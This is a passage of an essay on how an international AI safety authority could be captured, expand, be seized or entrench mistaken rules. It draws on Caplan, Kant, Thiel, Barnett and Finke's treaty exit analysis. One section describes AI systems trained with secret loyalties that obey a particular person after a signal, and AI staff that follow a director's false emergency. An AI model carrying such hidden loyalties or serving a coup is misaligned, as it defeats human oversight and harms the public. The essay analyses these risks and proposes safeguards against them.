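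The target was a dictator's army, so this was a misuse of the inspectorate but not yet oppression. Still, it suggests that Henry Wallace was quite reasonable to warn in 1946 that inspections of the Soviet Union could help the United States plan an attack. The State Department spokesman said Iraq was a unique case because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. A common authority that could restrain an unwilling great power would not be voluntary either, so in this respect it would resemble UNSCOM more than an ordinary treaty.

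The strongest member could use captured access to oppress others only if it also controlled the authority's decisions. It might gain that control by choosing the officials who judge violations, or by supplying so much of the budget that no other member dared to outvote it, even under fair voting rules.

### Expansion of the agency's mandate

An agency can also acquire new powers without anybody planning it. TIME describes the "slow slide into espionage" of UNSCOM, whose inspectors had come to Iraq to verify the destruction of weapons. When Iraq would not cooperate, they turned to spying to find what it was hiding, still trying to do the job the UN had given them.

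The American economist Bryan Caplan imagines a much larger expansion in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In his scenario, governments first sign a treaty on one environmental problem. Environmentalists point out that many others remain, and that dealing with each by unanimous treaty is hopeless. Governments therefore sign a single treaty that binds them to a common environmental policy, and use economic pressure to make the remaining countries join. Because environmental policy affects the whole economy, an agency strong enough to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. Caplan thinks this would make a world government substantially more likely, though not inevitable.

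An agency for AI could expand in a similar way. It might begin with large data centres and later, if developers no longer needed them, ask for access to ordinary computers. Because people use AI in many kinds of work, the agency's safety rules could also become rules about banking, medicine and the press.

Caplan cites the European Union as evidence that such growth can happen. Countries that had fought each other for centuries moved, by his estimate, perhaps halfway to a regional government without conquest. The EU is also evidence that growth need not lead to oppression, since its members remain democracies with their own armies, and Britain was able to leave. Expansion is dangerous mostly because whoever captures or seizes an agency gets all the powers it has gathered, including those it gathered for good reasons.

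### Seizure by insiders

A plotter inside an authority has always needed many people's help. Even a dictator today depends on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an order, leak a plan or stay at home. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could change this. If machines could do these people's work, a ruler would no longer need their consent.

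The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in skills useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber-attack. Forethought, which published the report, lists three ways in which such AI would make a coup easier:

- An institution's leaders could have an AI workforce that was loyal only to them.
- Somebody could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
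- A few people could have exclusive access to the capabilities that a coup requires.

Suppose an international authority replaces most of its guards and analysts with AI. Its director, who has the right to command the systems in an emergency, declares one. Human guards might have asked whether the emergency was real, but the systems obey. Alternatively, an engineer might train the systems to follow the authority's rules until a particular person gives a signal, and then to obey that person. Human conspirators have to recruit each other one at a time, and any of them may talk. Copying the model also copies its hidden loyalty, even if the people who install the copies don't know about it.

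*AI-enabled coups* identifies the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use AI to stage a coup, and warns that this could happen even in an established democracy. If an authority built the most capable AI itself, its head would also lead a frontier project, so it would offer a plotter much more than an authority that only inspected other people's laboratories.

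Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers. A safety authority may exist to keep dangerous capabilities away from most people, which conflicts with sharing them. It could reduce this conflict by giving access only to a few institutions with reasons to distrust each other, such as member governments and a court.

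How soon this could happen depends partly on the development of machines that can use force. Software can plan a coup, but people or machines still have to hold the capital. As long as armies consist mainly of people, soldiers' ability to refuse orders is a safeguard. That safeguard weakens as governments hand more of the fighting to drones, or as AI gets better at persuading soldiers to obey.

### Monitoring that governments turn on their own citizens

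An authority can contribute to oppression even if its own officials behave well. It might require every member to monitor laboratories, data centres and orders for DNA, but have so few inspectors that national police forces collect most of the records. A government could then search those records for journalists and opposition leaders, and tell anyone who objects that the treaty requires the monitoring. The authority might learn of the abuse but hesitate to complain, because an offended government might stop looking for weapons.

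The journalist Robert Wright, whom Caplan quotes, thought people would give up little by accepting international inspection. He asked whether they would rather lose sovereignty over their lives or over their freezers, which inspectors might search for anthrax if evidence pointed that way. Caplan calls this "best-case thinking". Wright assumes that inspectors would search only when the evidence justified it, but a government looking for an excuse can invent the evidence. The constant recordings in Bostrom's surveillance proposal would give such a government plenty of material for doing so.

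Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last longer. After Stalin's death, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet Union in fear. If that is right, new monitoring would make the least difference where the secret police are already effective, and more where governments want to suppress dissent but cannot find the dissenters. A safety treaty that every country joined would bring equipment and training to those governments too.

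### Why Kant preferred separate states

In an essay of 1793, Kant wrote that constant wars must eventually push states towards a common constitution, just as violence had forced individuals to accept public law. But if peace under a single head would endanger freedom more than war did, by leading to "the most fearful despotism", he thought states should remain separate and form a federation under agreed law.

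Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* that separate states, even at risk of war, were better than one power that had overgrown the rest. He thought that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that the result is a "soulless despotism" that destroys the beginnings of good and finally collapses into anarchy. He hoped instead for a peace that rested on a balance of powers and "their most vigorous competition", whereas despotism makes peace on "the graveyard of freedom" by weakening everybody.

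Readers disagree about what Kant was rejecting. Fang reports that Pauline Kleingeld thinks he objected only to creating a world state by force, and that Arthur Ripstein takes the passage as a rejection of colonialism. Fang replies that violent origins do not make a state despotic, since Kant believed most states had begun violently. On Fang's reading, Kant feared what an established world state would become, for two reasons. First, its affairs would be so far from most people's lives that they would lose interest in discussing them, and public discussion was Kant's main hope for reforming any government. Second, a world state would have no rivals. A king who fears his neighbours needs a rich country, so he has to leave merchants and manufacturers some freedom, which helps people educate themselves and criticise him. A world ruler would not need that wealth, so he would not have to allow the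 freedom that leads to criticism.

Kant's claim that laws weaken over distance seems dated, because a modern government can enforce a rule on another continent within minutes. Better communications help less with the public's lack of interest, and they don't change a global authority's lack of rivals. Kant also never gave up the ideal of a world republic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) says he recommended a federation of free states for the world as it was, as a middle course between a republic of all humanity and a universal despotism.

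In *The Illusion of World Government*, published in Foreign Affairs in 1949, the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued that a government depends on a community that mostly accepts it, that no such community existed worldwide, and that no constitution could produce one on demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how this leads to tyranny. Citizens of an established country obey most laws from habit and loyalty, but a world government set up before its peoples had comparable ties would have to use authoritarian methods to make them obey.

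This problem is serious for an authority created quickly in response to a new technology, because loyalty has no time to develop. It is less serious for an agency that deals only with governments and a few laboratories, since most people would never have to obey it directly. Niebuhr also thought that deeper social ties could eventually make a world federation feasible. Koenig-Archibugi's *The controversial case for a world government* argues that even today a world government may be more plausible than people assume, and need not bring tyranny.

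### Caplan's totalitarian threat

Totalitarian governments are the extreme case of oppression, because they try to remake human behaviour as well as control it. They typically have an official ideology, a single party under a leader, a police force that uses terror, and control of the army, the media and the economy. Caplan cites estimates that the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, the Nazis 25 million and Maoist China 65 million. None of the three remained totalitarian for very long, and Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or lucky.

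Nazi Germany lasted less than 13 years, and only a crushing military defeat ended it. Hitler had no serious opponents at home, and his generals favoured a less aggressive policy, so Caplan thinks a more cautious Hitler would have ruled until he died. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died, and their systems softened only under their successors. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers and admitted some of Stalin's crimes, which demoralised the party. The men who removed him stopped public discussion of those crimes but did not bring back mass murder. By 1985 reliable veterans of the Stalin years were hard to find, and the party chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who lost control of his own moderate reforms. In China, Deng Xiaoping won the power struggle after Mao's death in 1976 and in practice returned farming to private hands. China remained a dictatorship but was no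 longer totalitarian.

Caplan points out that communism was most secure when it worked worst, while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good. In his view, the system ended because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to preserve it, rather than because it worked badly, as many people believe. A more ruthless party could have considered only hardliners for the top job, and Mao could have had Deng killed.

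New leaders lost faith largely because freer countries existed. News that people elsewhere were richer and happier leaked in, and senior officials were the most likely to see it for themselves. A regime could prevent this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, and raising a generation of leaders who knew nothing else. But totalitarian societies are bad at producing new ideas, so an isolated one keeps falling further behind until its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk.

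A totalitarian world state would not face this choice. Its officials could not visit a better country, and no rival could overtake it. Stagnation might even help it, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid changes that threaten the regime". A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, would have much of the same protection, as long as none liberalised or fell too far behind.

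Caplan thinks technology could make such a state more secure. Brain scans or genetic tests might keep sceptics out of the party, and extending leaders' lives would postpone the problem of succession. The regime's survival depends more on the next generation of leaders than on the general public.

Caplan also expects totalitarian governments to be bad at preventing some catastrophes. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. When one man decides everything, his quirks can doom millions, and his subordinates are afraid to bring bad news. A safety authority that became totalitarian could therefore fail at the task that justified it. He adds that such governments are good at tasks that need only resources and force, such as Stalin's atomic bomb project.

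Caplan puts the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next 1,000 years, and then last for at least another 1,000, at 5 per cent. He also gives estimates for particular circumstances:

| Circumstance | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| Everything known in 2008 | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
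| The number of independent countries does not fall in 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These numbers are guesswork, as Caplan says, and do not come from a statistical model. He offers them because people who give a number have to say how worried they are and revise the number when they learn something new. He also has little historical evidence, since he counts the linked collapses of the Soviet bloc as basically a single observation.

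Caplan puts the chance of lasting totalitarianism at 5 per cent overall, and at 25 per cent if the world has only one country. These estimates are consistent only if he puts the chance of ending up with one country at no more than 20 per cent, since a quarter of 20 is already 5.

Much of the jump from 0.1 to 25 per cent follows from what he is estimating, so it is weaker evidence that unification is dangerous than it appears. A world that still has some 200 independent countries can hardly have a world totalitarian government, however badly those countries treat their people. The 0.1 per cent is therefore a poor guide to the chance of widespread tyranny without unification. The 25 per cent is relevant to an inspectorate or a licensing body, which would leave the number of countries unchanged, only if that body is likely to grow into a world state.

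Caplan accepts that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil, but he doubts that people are good at recognising such cases. Many twentieth-century problems that seemed intolerable turned out to be less bad than the remedies, and countries that waged "total war" on poverty often starved. He fears that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the rationale for a world government that later became totalitarian.

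### Fear as a source of consent

Peter Thiel, an American technology investor, has put this fear in religious terms. In some Christian traditions, the Antichrist unites humanity under one rule before the end of the world. Thiel told the New York Times in a 2025 interview that "one-world governance" is the default political answer to all existential risks, and that the Antichrist would take over by talking about Armageddon "nonstop" (quoted in Lonsdale, *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*).

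Thiel's argument would explain how a world state could arise without conquering anybody, and it does not require the theology. People hear constantly that AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change could destroy them. No single country can remove these dangers, so a worldwide regulator seems the only remedy. Somebody then offers what WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist* calls "peace and safety", a phrase from the New Testament, and frightened people willingly give up their freedom. D'Ancona's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist* reports that, in the same interview, Thiel asked people who discuss existential risks to count a one-world state among them.

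Thiel developed the argument in an essay with a co-author, "Voyages to the End of the World", which the religious magazine First Things published in November 2025. *EA as Antichrist*, a forum post, reconstructs the practical case behind it. According to the post, Thiel thinks that AI will change the world less than its critics fear, and that it is the only likely source of technological growth in the near future. He reasons that without growth, people fight over limited resources, so society should accept more risk from new technologies.

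The Baruch Plan partly supports this argument. Fear of the bomb helped to produce the plan, but it failed partly because the United States and the Soviet Union feared each other. A shared danger makes governments want a common authority only if they fear the danger more than they fear whoever would run the authority.

Thiel published a second essay on the subject in 2026. Fortune (2026) objects that his Antichrist, who speaks of safety, ethics and global coordination, looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. His interest in avoiding regulation is a reason to check his argument, but it does not refute it. A bigger weakness is that his account offers no way to tell an honest scientist from an aspiring tyrant, who might both give the same warning about the same real danger. By itself, the account also counts as much against a treaty with a few dozen inspectors as against a world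 state. To judge a particular proposal, people still have to ask how large the danger is and what powers the proposal would create.

### Tyranny without a common authority

The arguments of Kant, Caplan and Thiel are most persuasive if the alternative to a common authority is a world of independent states. But a race to build advanced AI might have a single winner that answered to nobody, such as the project board in Forethought's account. The board would then have unchecked power from the beginning, without any need for capture, expansion or seizure.

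Bostrom raised a version of this objection with Caplan before the chapter appeared. He suggested that a nation or group of nations could use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest of the world, and that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan answered that major moves towards world government would happen democratically or not at all. He thought modern communications made it very unlikely that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves long enough to dominate the world.

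That answer depends on how quickly an advantage turns into power. If rivals can copy a model within a year, and conquest takes a decade, Caplan is right. If AI speeds up its own improvement, a lead of months might be enough. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Clare (2024) thinks one totalitarian state is unlikely to dominate the world, but that AI could give a state decisive military and economic advantages and better means of suppressing dissent. He lists conquest, control of a great power and control of a world government as possible starting points for lasting totalitarianism. A treaty that prevented world government would leave the first two possible.

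Insiders could also stage a coup with or without a joint authority. During a race, company executives or heads of state could attempt one, and they would have good excuses for secrecy and emergency powers. A joint authority would at least have members who distrusted one another and wanted to see what its staff were doing. But separate AI projects can check each other, and merging them would remove that check. A merger therefore reduces the danger from insiders only if one project would otherwise have pulled too far ahead for the others to restrain it.

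A race might also leave several powers in balance. This would preserve the protections that Kant and Caplan valued, although the rivals could all be tyrannies, like Orwell's three superstates. Expecting such a balance is a good reason to avoid creating a strong authority. But anyone who expects a single winner has to choose between two kinds of concentrated power, and an authority that many states negotiated in advance would probably be less bad than a victor who owed them nothing.

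The reply supports some authorities much more than others. An authority that prevented anyone, including itself, from gaining a decisive advantage in AI would preserve the kind of independent rivals that helped end past tyrannies. If the authority built an AI that gave it such an advantage, those rivals would survive only as long as the people controlling it allowed.

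## Why an authority's mistakes could become hard to correct

Suppose governments sign a treaty in 2030 that sets up an agency and bans training AI systems above a certain size, because nobody can tell whether such systems would stay under control. Suppose also that this is the right decision. Ten years later, researchers find a method that seems to make large systems safe. The only conclusive test is to train one, which the treaty forbids. Changing the treaty requires every member's consent, and two members refuse because their companies sell the best systems the ban allows. The ban stays in force, although nobody has abused any power and the agency's own staff would like to lift it.

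This agency is entrenched but not oppressive. A government can also be oppressive without being entrenched. In 1975 Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, suspended civil liberties and jailed her opponents, but she called an election in 1977 and lost. Courts and bills of rights are useful against rulers like Gandhi, but they would do little about the agency's ban, which violates nobody's legal rights. Entrenchment also makes later oppression worse, because people who could not repeal a mistaken rule may be unable to remove a bad director either.

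### How a temporary pause could become permanent

In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2023) warned that a pause might last much longer than its supporters intended. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

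Some moratoriums end quickly, as the one on recombinant DNA research did in the 1970s, but others do not. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. The plan was partly a return to earlier policy, since Germany had already legislated to phase out nuclear power in 2002 and had only recently postponed the closures.

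Barnett thought a pause on AI would tend to be extended, for two reasons. First, people worry that AI systems could hide their intentions even under close examination, and he knew of no way to prove that a system was not doing this. If companies had to prove safety before resuming, they might fail for decades. Second, chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, so developers could make a sudden leap when it ended. A longer pause would allow a larger leap, which would strengthen the argument for extending the pause again.

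He also thought a very long pause would need harsh enforcement. By his estimate, the computation needed to train human-level AI might eventually cost only about $1 million at 2023 prices, and the price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945. If the price halved every two and a half years, the cost would fall to about $1,000 in 25 years. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers and stop people from publishing better algorithms. Barnett concluded, with some uncertainty, that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require "a global police state".

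Several readers disagreed. One thought that states would almost certainly abandon a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. If so, Barnett has shown that a very long pause would fail, but has given little reason to fear a police state. Barnett replied that about 26 per cent of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, so totalitarian government is not a remote possibility. Another reader said that a ban which made chips ten times more expensive would discourage companies from developing better ones, so computation might not keep getting cheaper. One supporter of a moratorium said that governments should build a "stop button" even though they might not need it, because if they waited until they knew they needed it, it would be too late to build one.

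The most developed reply is *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, published in October 2023 by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Its main example of restricting a technology without a police state is American nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules until new plants were uneconomical, and no company started building one between 1978 and 2013. The rules applied only in the United States, but they seem to have held back research everywhere, and countries that build reactors today still use designs from before 1970.

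This is a good answer to Barnett's fear of tyranny, but it makes the fear of entrenchment more plausible. If the rules on nuclear power were too strict, as many people believe, a democracy with regular elections and a free press failed to correct a mistake for 35 years.

The comparison is weaker over longer periods. AI Impacts acknowledges that most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years. It doubts that a police state could sustain a ban for 1,000 years any better than ordinary institutions could, because either would have to persuade each new generation to keep the ban. A reader of the essay on the forum LessWrong objected that new surveillance technology might remove the threat of an uprising, which past governments always had to consider. The same reader doubted that even a 50-year ban was tolerable, since most of their loved ones would die of old age before it ended.

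How much harm a mistaken ban would do depends on how well the world would fare without the technology. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* estimated a chance of about 20 per cent that AI will destroy the world, but a chance of more than 50 per cent of catastrophe or severe decline within a century if the world never gets AI. AI Impacts considered the second estimate far too gloomy and expected slow improvement to continue. Someone who agrees with AI Impacts can accept a fairly high risk that a pause will last too long.

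### What keeps a mistaken rule in place

The simplest obstacle is an amendment rule that requires many parties to agree. If a treaty has 20 members and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of supporting a repeal, all 20 will support it only 36 per cent of the time. With 190 members, they would almost never all agree. Real governments influence one another, so these figures are too low, but that influence can also lead a group of governments to refuse together.

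Members who cannot repeal a rule may still defy it, which is a crude way of correcting mistakes. If one country lifts a ban and nothing terrible happens, the others learn that the ban was unnecessary. A monopoly of force would let the authority prevent such experiments. When a technology could kill everyone, the authority exists to prevent them, so it cannot give up this power without failing at its task.

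A ban also stops people from collecting the evidence that would justify lifting it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that a lack of accidents under restrictions is poor evidence that AI would be safe without them. Officials could therefore treat a decade without accidents as a sign that the ban was working, and a decade with accidents as a sign that the world still needed it. If the relevant files are secret, outsiders cannot easily challenge either conclusion.

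People also come to depend on a rule. Inspectors build careers on enforcing it, and it protects companies with permitted products from competition by better products. Barnett expected that people who feared losing their jobs to AI might take over the campaign for a pause and extend the pause for their own reasons. Finke warns that if a treaty promised to relax its limits after a period without incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident.

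These obstacles have existed for as long as governments have, yet institutions have still changed. Officials die, and their successors interpret the rules differently or stop believing in them. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI could remove this source of change. An AI system's makers could store exact copies of it in many places and use error correction to keep them from degrading. When a new question arose, the authority could ask an original copy how the founders' instructions applied, and it could reset any working system whose judgement had drifted. According to the paper, such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

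This is a claim about what would be technically possible, and it assumes that people can build AI that reliably follows instructions. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that better prediction would make powerful people less likely to lose their position by mistake. It also suggests that power could become permanent if defence became much easier than attack, for example if nobody could conquer a star system that others had settled.

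The same technology could protect a rule that allows correction. Founders might instruct the AI to enforce an expiry date, or to hold an honest referendum every ten years, and later officials could not cancel it. But the founders would have to design the procedure well the first time, because a flaw in it would be just as hard to remove.

### How long an authority might last

Suppose an authority has the same chance, *p*, of being overturned each year. Its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Its half-life, the time by which it has a 50% chance of having been overturned, is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *p*).

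| Yearly chance of being overturned | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 13% | About 2 in a billion |
| 0.5% | 138 years | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | about 690 years | 90% | 37% |

A seemingly small change in the yearly chance can therefore decide whether an authority lasts for a generation or for centuries. Suppose the 2 per cent is divided equally among four separate dangers to the authority: foreign rivals, rebellious members, internal reformers and its own blunders. If the authority gained a monopoly of force and removed the first two, the yearly chance would fall to 1 per cent. If AI advisers then prevented most blunders and AI officials replaced the people who might have become reformers, the chance could approach 0.1 per cent.

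In reality, an authority's chance of ending varies from year to year and nobody knows it in advance, though how long the authority has survived is some evidence. If an authority was equally likely at the start to have a 2 per cent or a 0.1 per cent chance of ending each year, and it has lasted a century, there is an 87 per cent chance that it is the more durable kind, but by then it may be too late to do much about it.

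### The veto in the United Nations Charter

The five permanent members of the Security Council can each veto the Council's decisions and block amendments to the UN Charter. Under Article 108, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of all members, including all five permanent members. Any one of the five could therefore keep the veto in place even if all 188 other countries wanted to abolish it.

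Even so, states have amended the Charter. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United States and Britain abstained, but all five permanent members ratified the change within two years. Refusing would have offended the many newly independent countries that wanted seats, and the change left the veto intact.

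Members have also made some corrections without amending the Charter. It requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for important Council decisions, but in practice the Council does not count an abstention as a veto. In 1971 the Assembly gave China's seat, and with it a veto, to the government in Beijing despite American opposition. Other errors remain in the text, such as the clauses about the "enemy" states of the Second World War, which the world's leaders agreed in 2005 to delete.

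The veto has lasted 81 years. If it had a 2 per cent chance of being overturned each year, it would have had about a 19 per cent chance of lasting that long, so its age is only modest evidence that it is unusually durable. The amendment rule is much better evidence. The veto does less harm than an equally durable rule would in a stronger organisation, because the UN cannot coerce a great power and countries can manage outside it, as Switzerland did until 2002. A future authority that copied the amendment rule and also had real power over AI would be much harder to live with.

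### The five recognised nuclear powers

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. India tested a device in 1974 and could not join as a recognised nuclear power unless the parties amended the treaty. An amendment needs a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return for the other countries' promise, the five agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline.

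The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally required its parties to decide after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. A series of fixed periods would have given countries without nuclear weapons a regular chance to ask what the five recognized nuclear powers had done about disarmament, and to threaten to let the treaty lapse. But that threat would have endangered everyone, because countries that expected the treaty to end might have started preparing to build nuclear weapons. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, without a formal vote, and agreed to strengthen the conferences that review it every five years.

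These conferences have given the other countries little leverage. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, reports that the May 2026 conference deadlocked over a single regional issue, Iran, and that the 2015 and 2022 conferences had also deadlocked over a regional issue. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. A failed conference does not automatically affect the treaty, so the five keep their status whether or not the others are satisfied.

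The same conferences also provide the best argument for the 1995 decision to extend the treaty permanently. If renewing it in 2026 had required a consensus, a dispute about one country could have ended it for all of its roughly 190 parties. The extension prevented this, but it also protected the privileges of the five nuclear-weapon states.

### How states have left earlier treaties

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, surveyed the exit terms of nuclear, naval, biological and environmental agreements for a workshop in July 2026. None of the treaties defined the point at which they would have succeeded and their restrictions should end. Their exit terms mainly covered members that wanted to leave before then.

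The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size and number of warships. Any party could end it for everyone, at the end of 1936 or later, by giving two years' notice, without having to give a reason. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934, so the treaty ended at the first opportunity. Finke still counts it as a relative success because it lasted 14 years.

Later arms control treaties usually let a state leave only if the state itself decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 but reversed the decision before it took effect. In 2003 it withdrew again, citing American hostility and a resolution of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Many governments never accepted the second withdrawal as valid, and the United States still considers North Korea to be in violation of the treaty.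 North Korea still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, despite these objections.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It was meant to last indefinitely, but the United States left in 2002, as the treaty's exit clause allowed. President George W. Bush said that the treaty stopped his government from developing protection against terrorists and "rogue" states, and that the world had changed since the Soviet Union collapsed. Supporters could say that the exit clause had allowed the United States to correct an outdated rule, while critics could say that it had let the stronger party abandon a useful restraint.

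Counting withdrawals can make a treaty seem more effective than it is. No country has left the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that his country had violated it. A government that would be embarrassed to leave a treaty formally may prefer to stay and cheat. No country has left the agreements that protect the ozone layer either, whereas the United States has twice given notice that it would leave the Paris climate agreement.

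If a treaty says nothing about exit, international law makes leaving difficult but not always impossible. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, all the parties together can end a treaty at any time. A single party can withdraw only if the parties meant to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Otherwise, it may appeal to a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. For an AI treaty, Finke thinks such a change might occur if a country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

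### Finke's proposal for an AI agreement

Finke imagines that China and the members of NATO have agreed to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. They can relax the agreement by raising the limit, gradually if they like. He judges each possible rule for doing so by four criteria, in this order of importance:

1. Accuracy: whether the rule loosens the limit when the danger has really fallen.
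2. Sovereignty: whether governments keep enough freedom to change their minds.
3. Verifiability: whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
4. Precedent: whether similar rules have worked before.

| Rule for relaxing or leaving | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
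| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Terms that members specify later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Only progress in preparedness, which includes safety research and society's readiness for AI, scores high on accuracy, but it is hard to measure. In an experiment Finke describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful material, and none succeeded on every test question. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on every question within five days. An expert council that had relaxed the limits after the first result would have made a serious mistake.

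Finke therefore recommends imposing the limits first and working out later how to relax them. Members would create an organisation to propose conditions covering uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The agreement would end after five years unless the members accepted the organisation's conditions or, failing that, extended the agreement by two years. A member could also leave after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

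He chose four months because the fastest construction of a major AI data centre took about that long. If an outsider suddenly obtained enough chips to compete, a longer notice period might let it get ahead of the members. If there were no capable outsiders, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

The proposal makes a mistaken ban unlikely to survive through inertia, but it gives a lot of power to a member that wants the ban to end. That member can reject every set of conditions for five years, refuse the extension and wait. Four months is also a long time in a close race. Finke assumes the United States is about seven months ahead of China, so a member that had secretly prepared before giving notice could gain more than half that lead.

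### Easy exit and hard exit

Making it hard for members to leave an authority entrenches its mistakes, but the race can restart if leaving is easy. If members can leave within months, each has to consider what the others would do as soon as they left. A cautious government might quietly stockpile chips and train engineers, and rivals that noticed might do the same. Members would then be racing in everything except the step the agreement forbids, even while it was still in force.

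Making exit harder reduces this fear, but members may then have to live with a bad rule for decades, or may break it. Finke warns that governments are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. The Soviet Union cheated on a treaty it was free to leave when it ran its biological weapons programme. Some governments would refuse to join without an exit clause.

Members could make it fairly easy to raise a limit for everyone at once, since this gives nobody a head start, and much harder for one member to withdraw. Choosing how many votes should be enough to raise a limit is difficult. A unanimity rule would let one member keep a mistaken limit in place, but under a simple majority rule, a reckless majority could expose everyone else to a catastrophe.

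#### Sunset dates

Under a sunset clause, an agreement ends on a fixed date unless its members act to continue it, so supporters of a rule have to justify it again. But the date may have little to do with the danger. Finke notes that developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the months before preparing for a surge, and that lobbyists would know when to concentrate their efforts. Relations between the members may also be poor when the date arrives. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The parties used the extension in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has now expired.

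Choosing a date is especially hard if AI speeds up research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, while institutions still worked at human speed. At that pace, Finke's five years would contain about 50 years of ordinary progress. Rules that were sensible at the start could be obsolete within months, but a much shorter term would leave the members negotiating almost constantly.

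#### Staged powers

An authority could also begin with modest powers and receive stronger ones only after its members had seen how it behaved. The ozone agreements worked somewhat like this. In 1985 governments signed a convention that mainly committed them to research, and two years later they added binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Ozone depletion was slow enough to allow a delay, but Finke thinks AI is moving too fast for this, so he would impose restrictions in the first stage and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them.

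If the powers come later, they may come too late, or a frightened public may grant them all at once after an accident. If the restrictions come first, the second stage may never arrive, because members who like the restrictions can keep disputing the conditions. Finke's five-year limit guards against this, but it brings back the problems of a sunset date. The organisation that writes the conditions may also prefer ones that let it continue to exist.

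#### Required renewal

Regular votes on whether to continue the authority would let members respond to new evidence without having to leave, but renewal can become a formality. Under American law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, yet for more than four decades presidents kept renewing the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. The UN Charter required the General Assembly to consider, after ten years, whether to hold a conference to review the Charter. In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold one "at an appropriate time", but it has never taken place.

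When a vote is more than a formality, each member whose consent is needed can demand something in return. Members could reduce this bargaining power by making the limit rise slightly every year unless a large majority voted to hold it. No single member could then keep a ban forever or end it overnight, and nobody would gain much by secretly preparing for the next small increase. This would work best if slightly smaller systems gave some warning of the danger. If the danger appeared suddenly at one step, members might vote to hold the limit only after somebody had reached that step.

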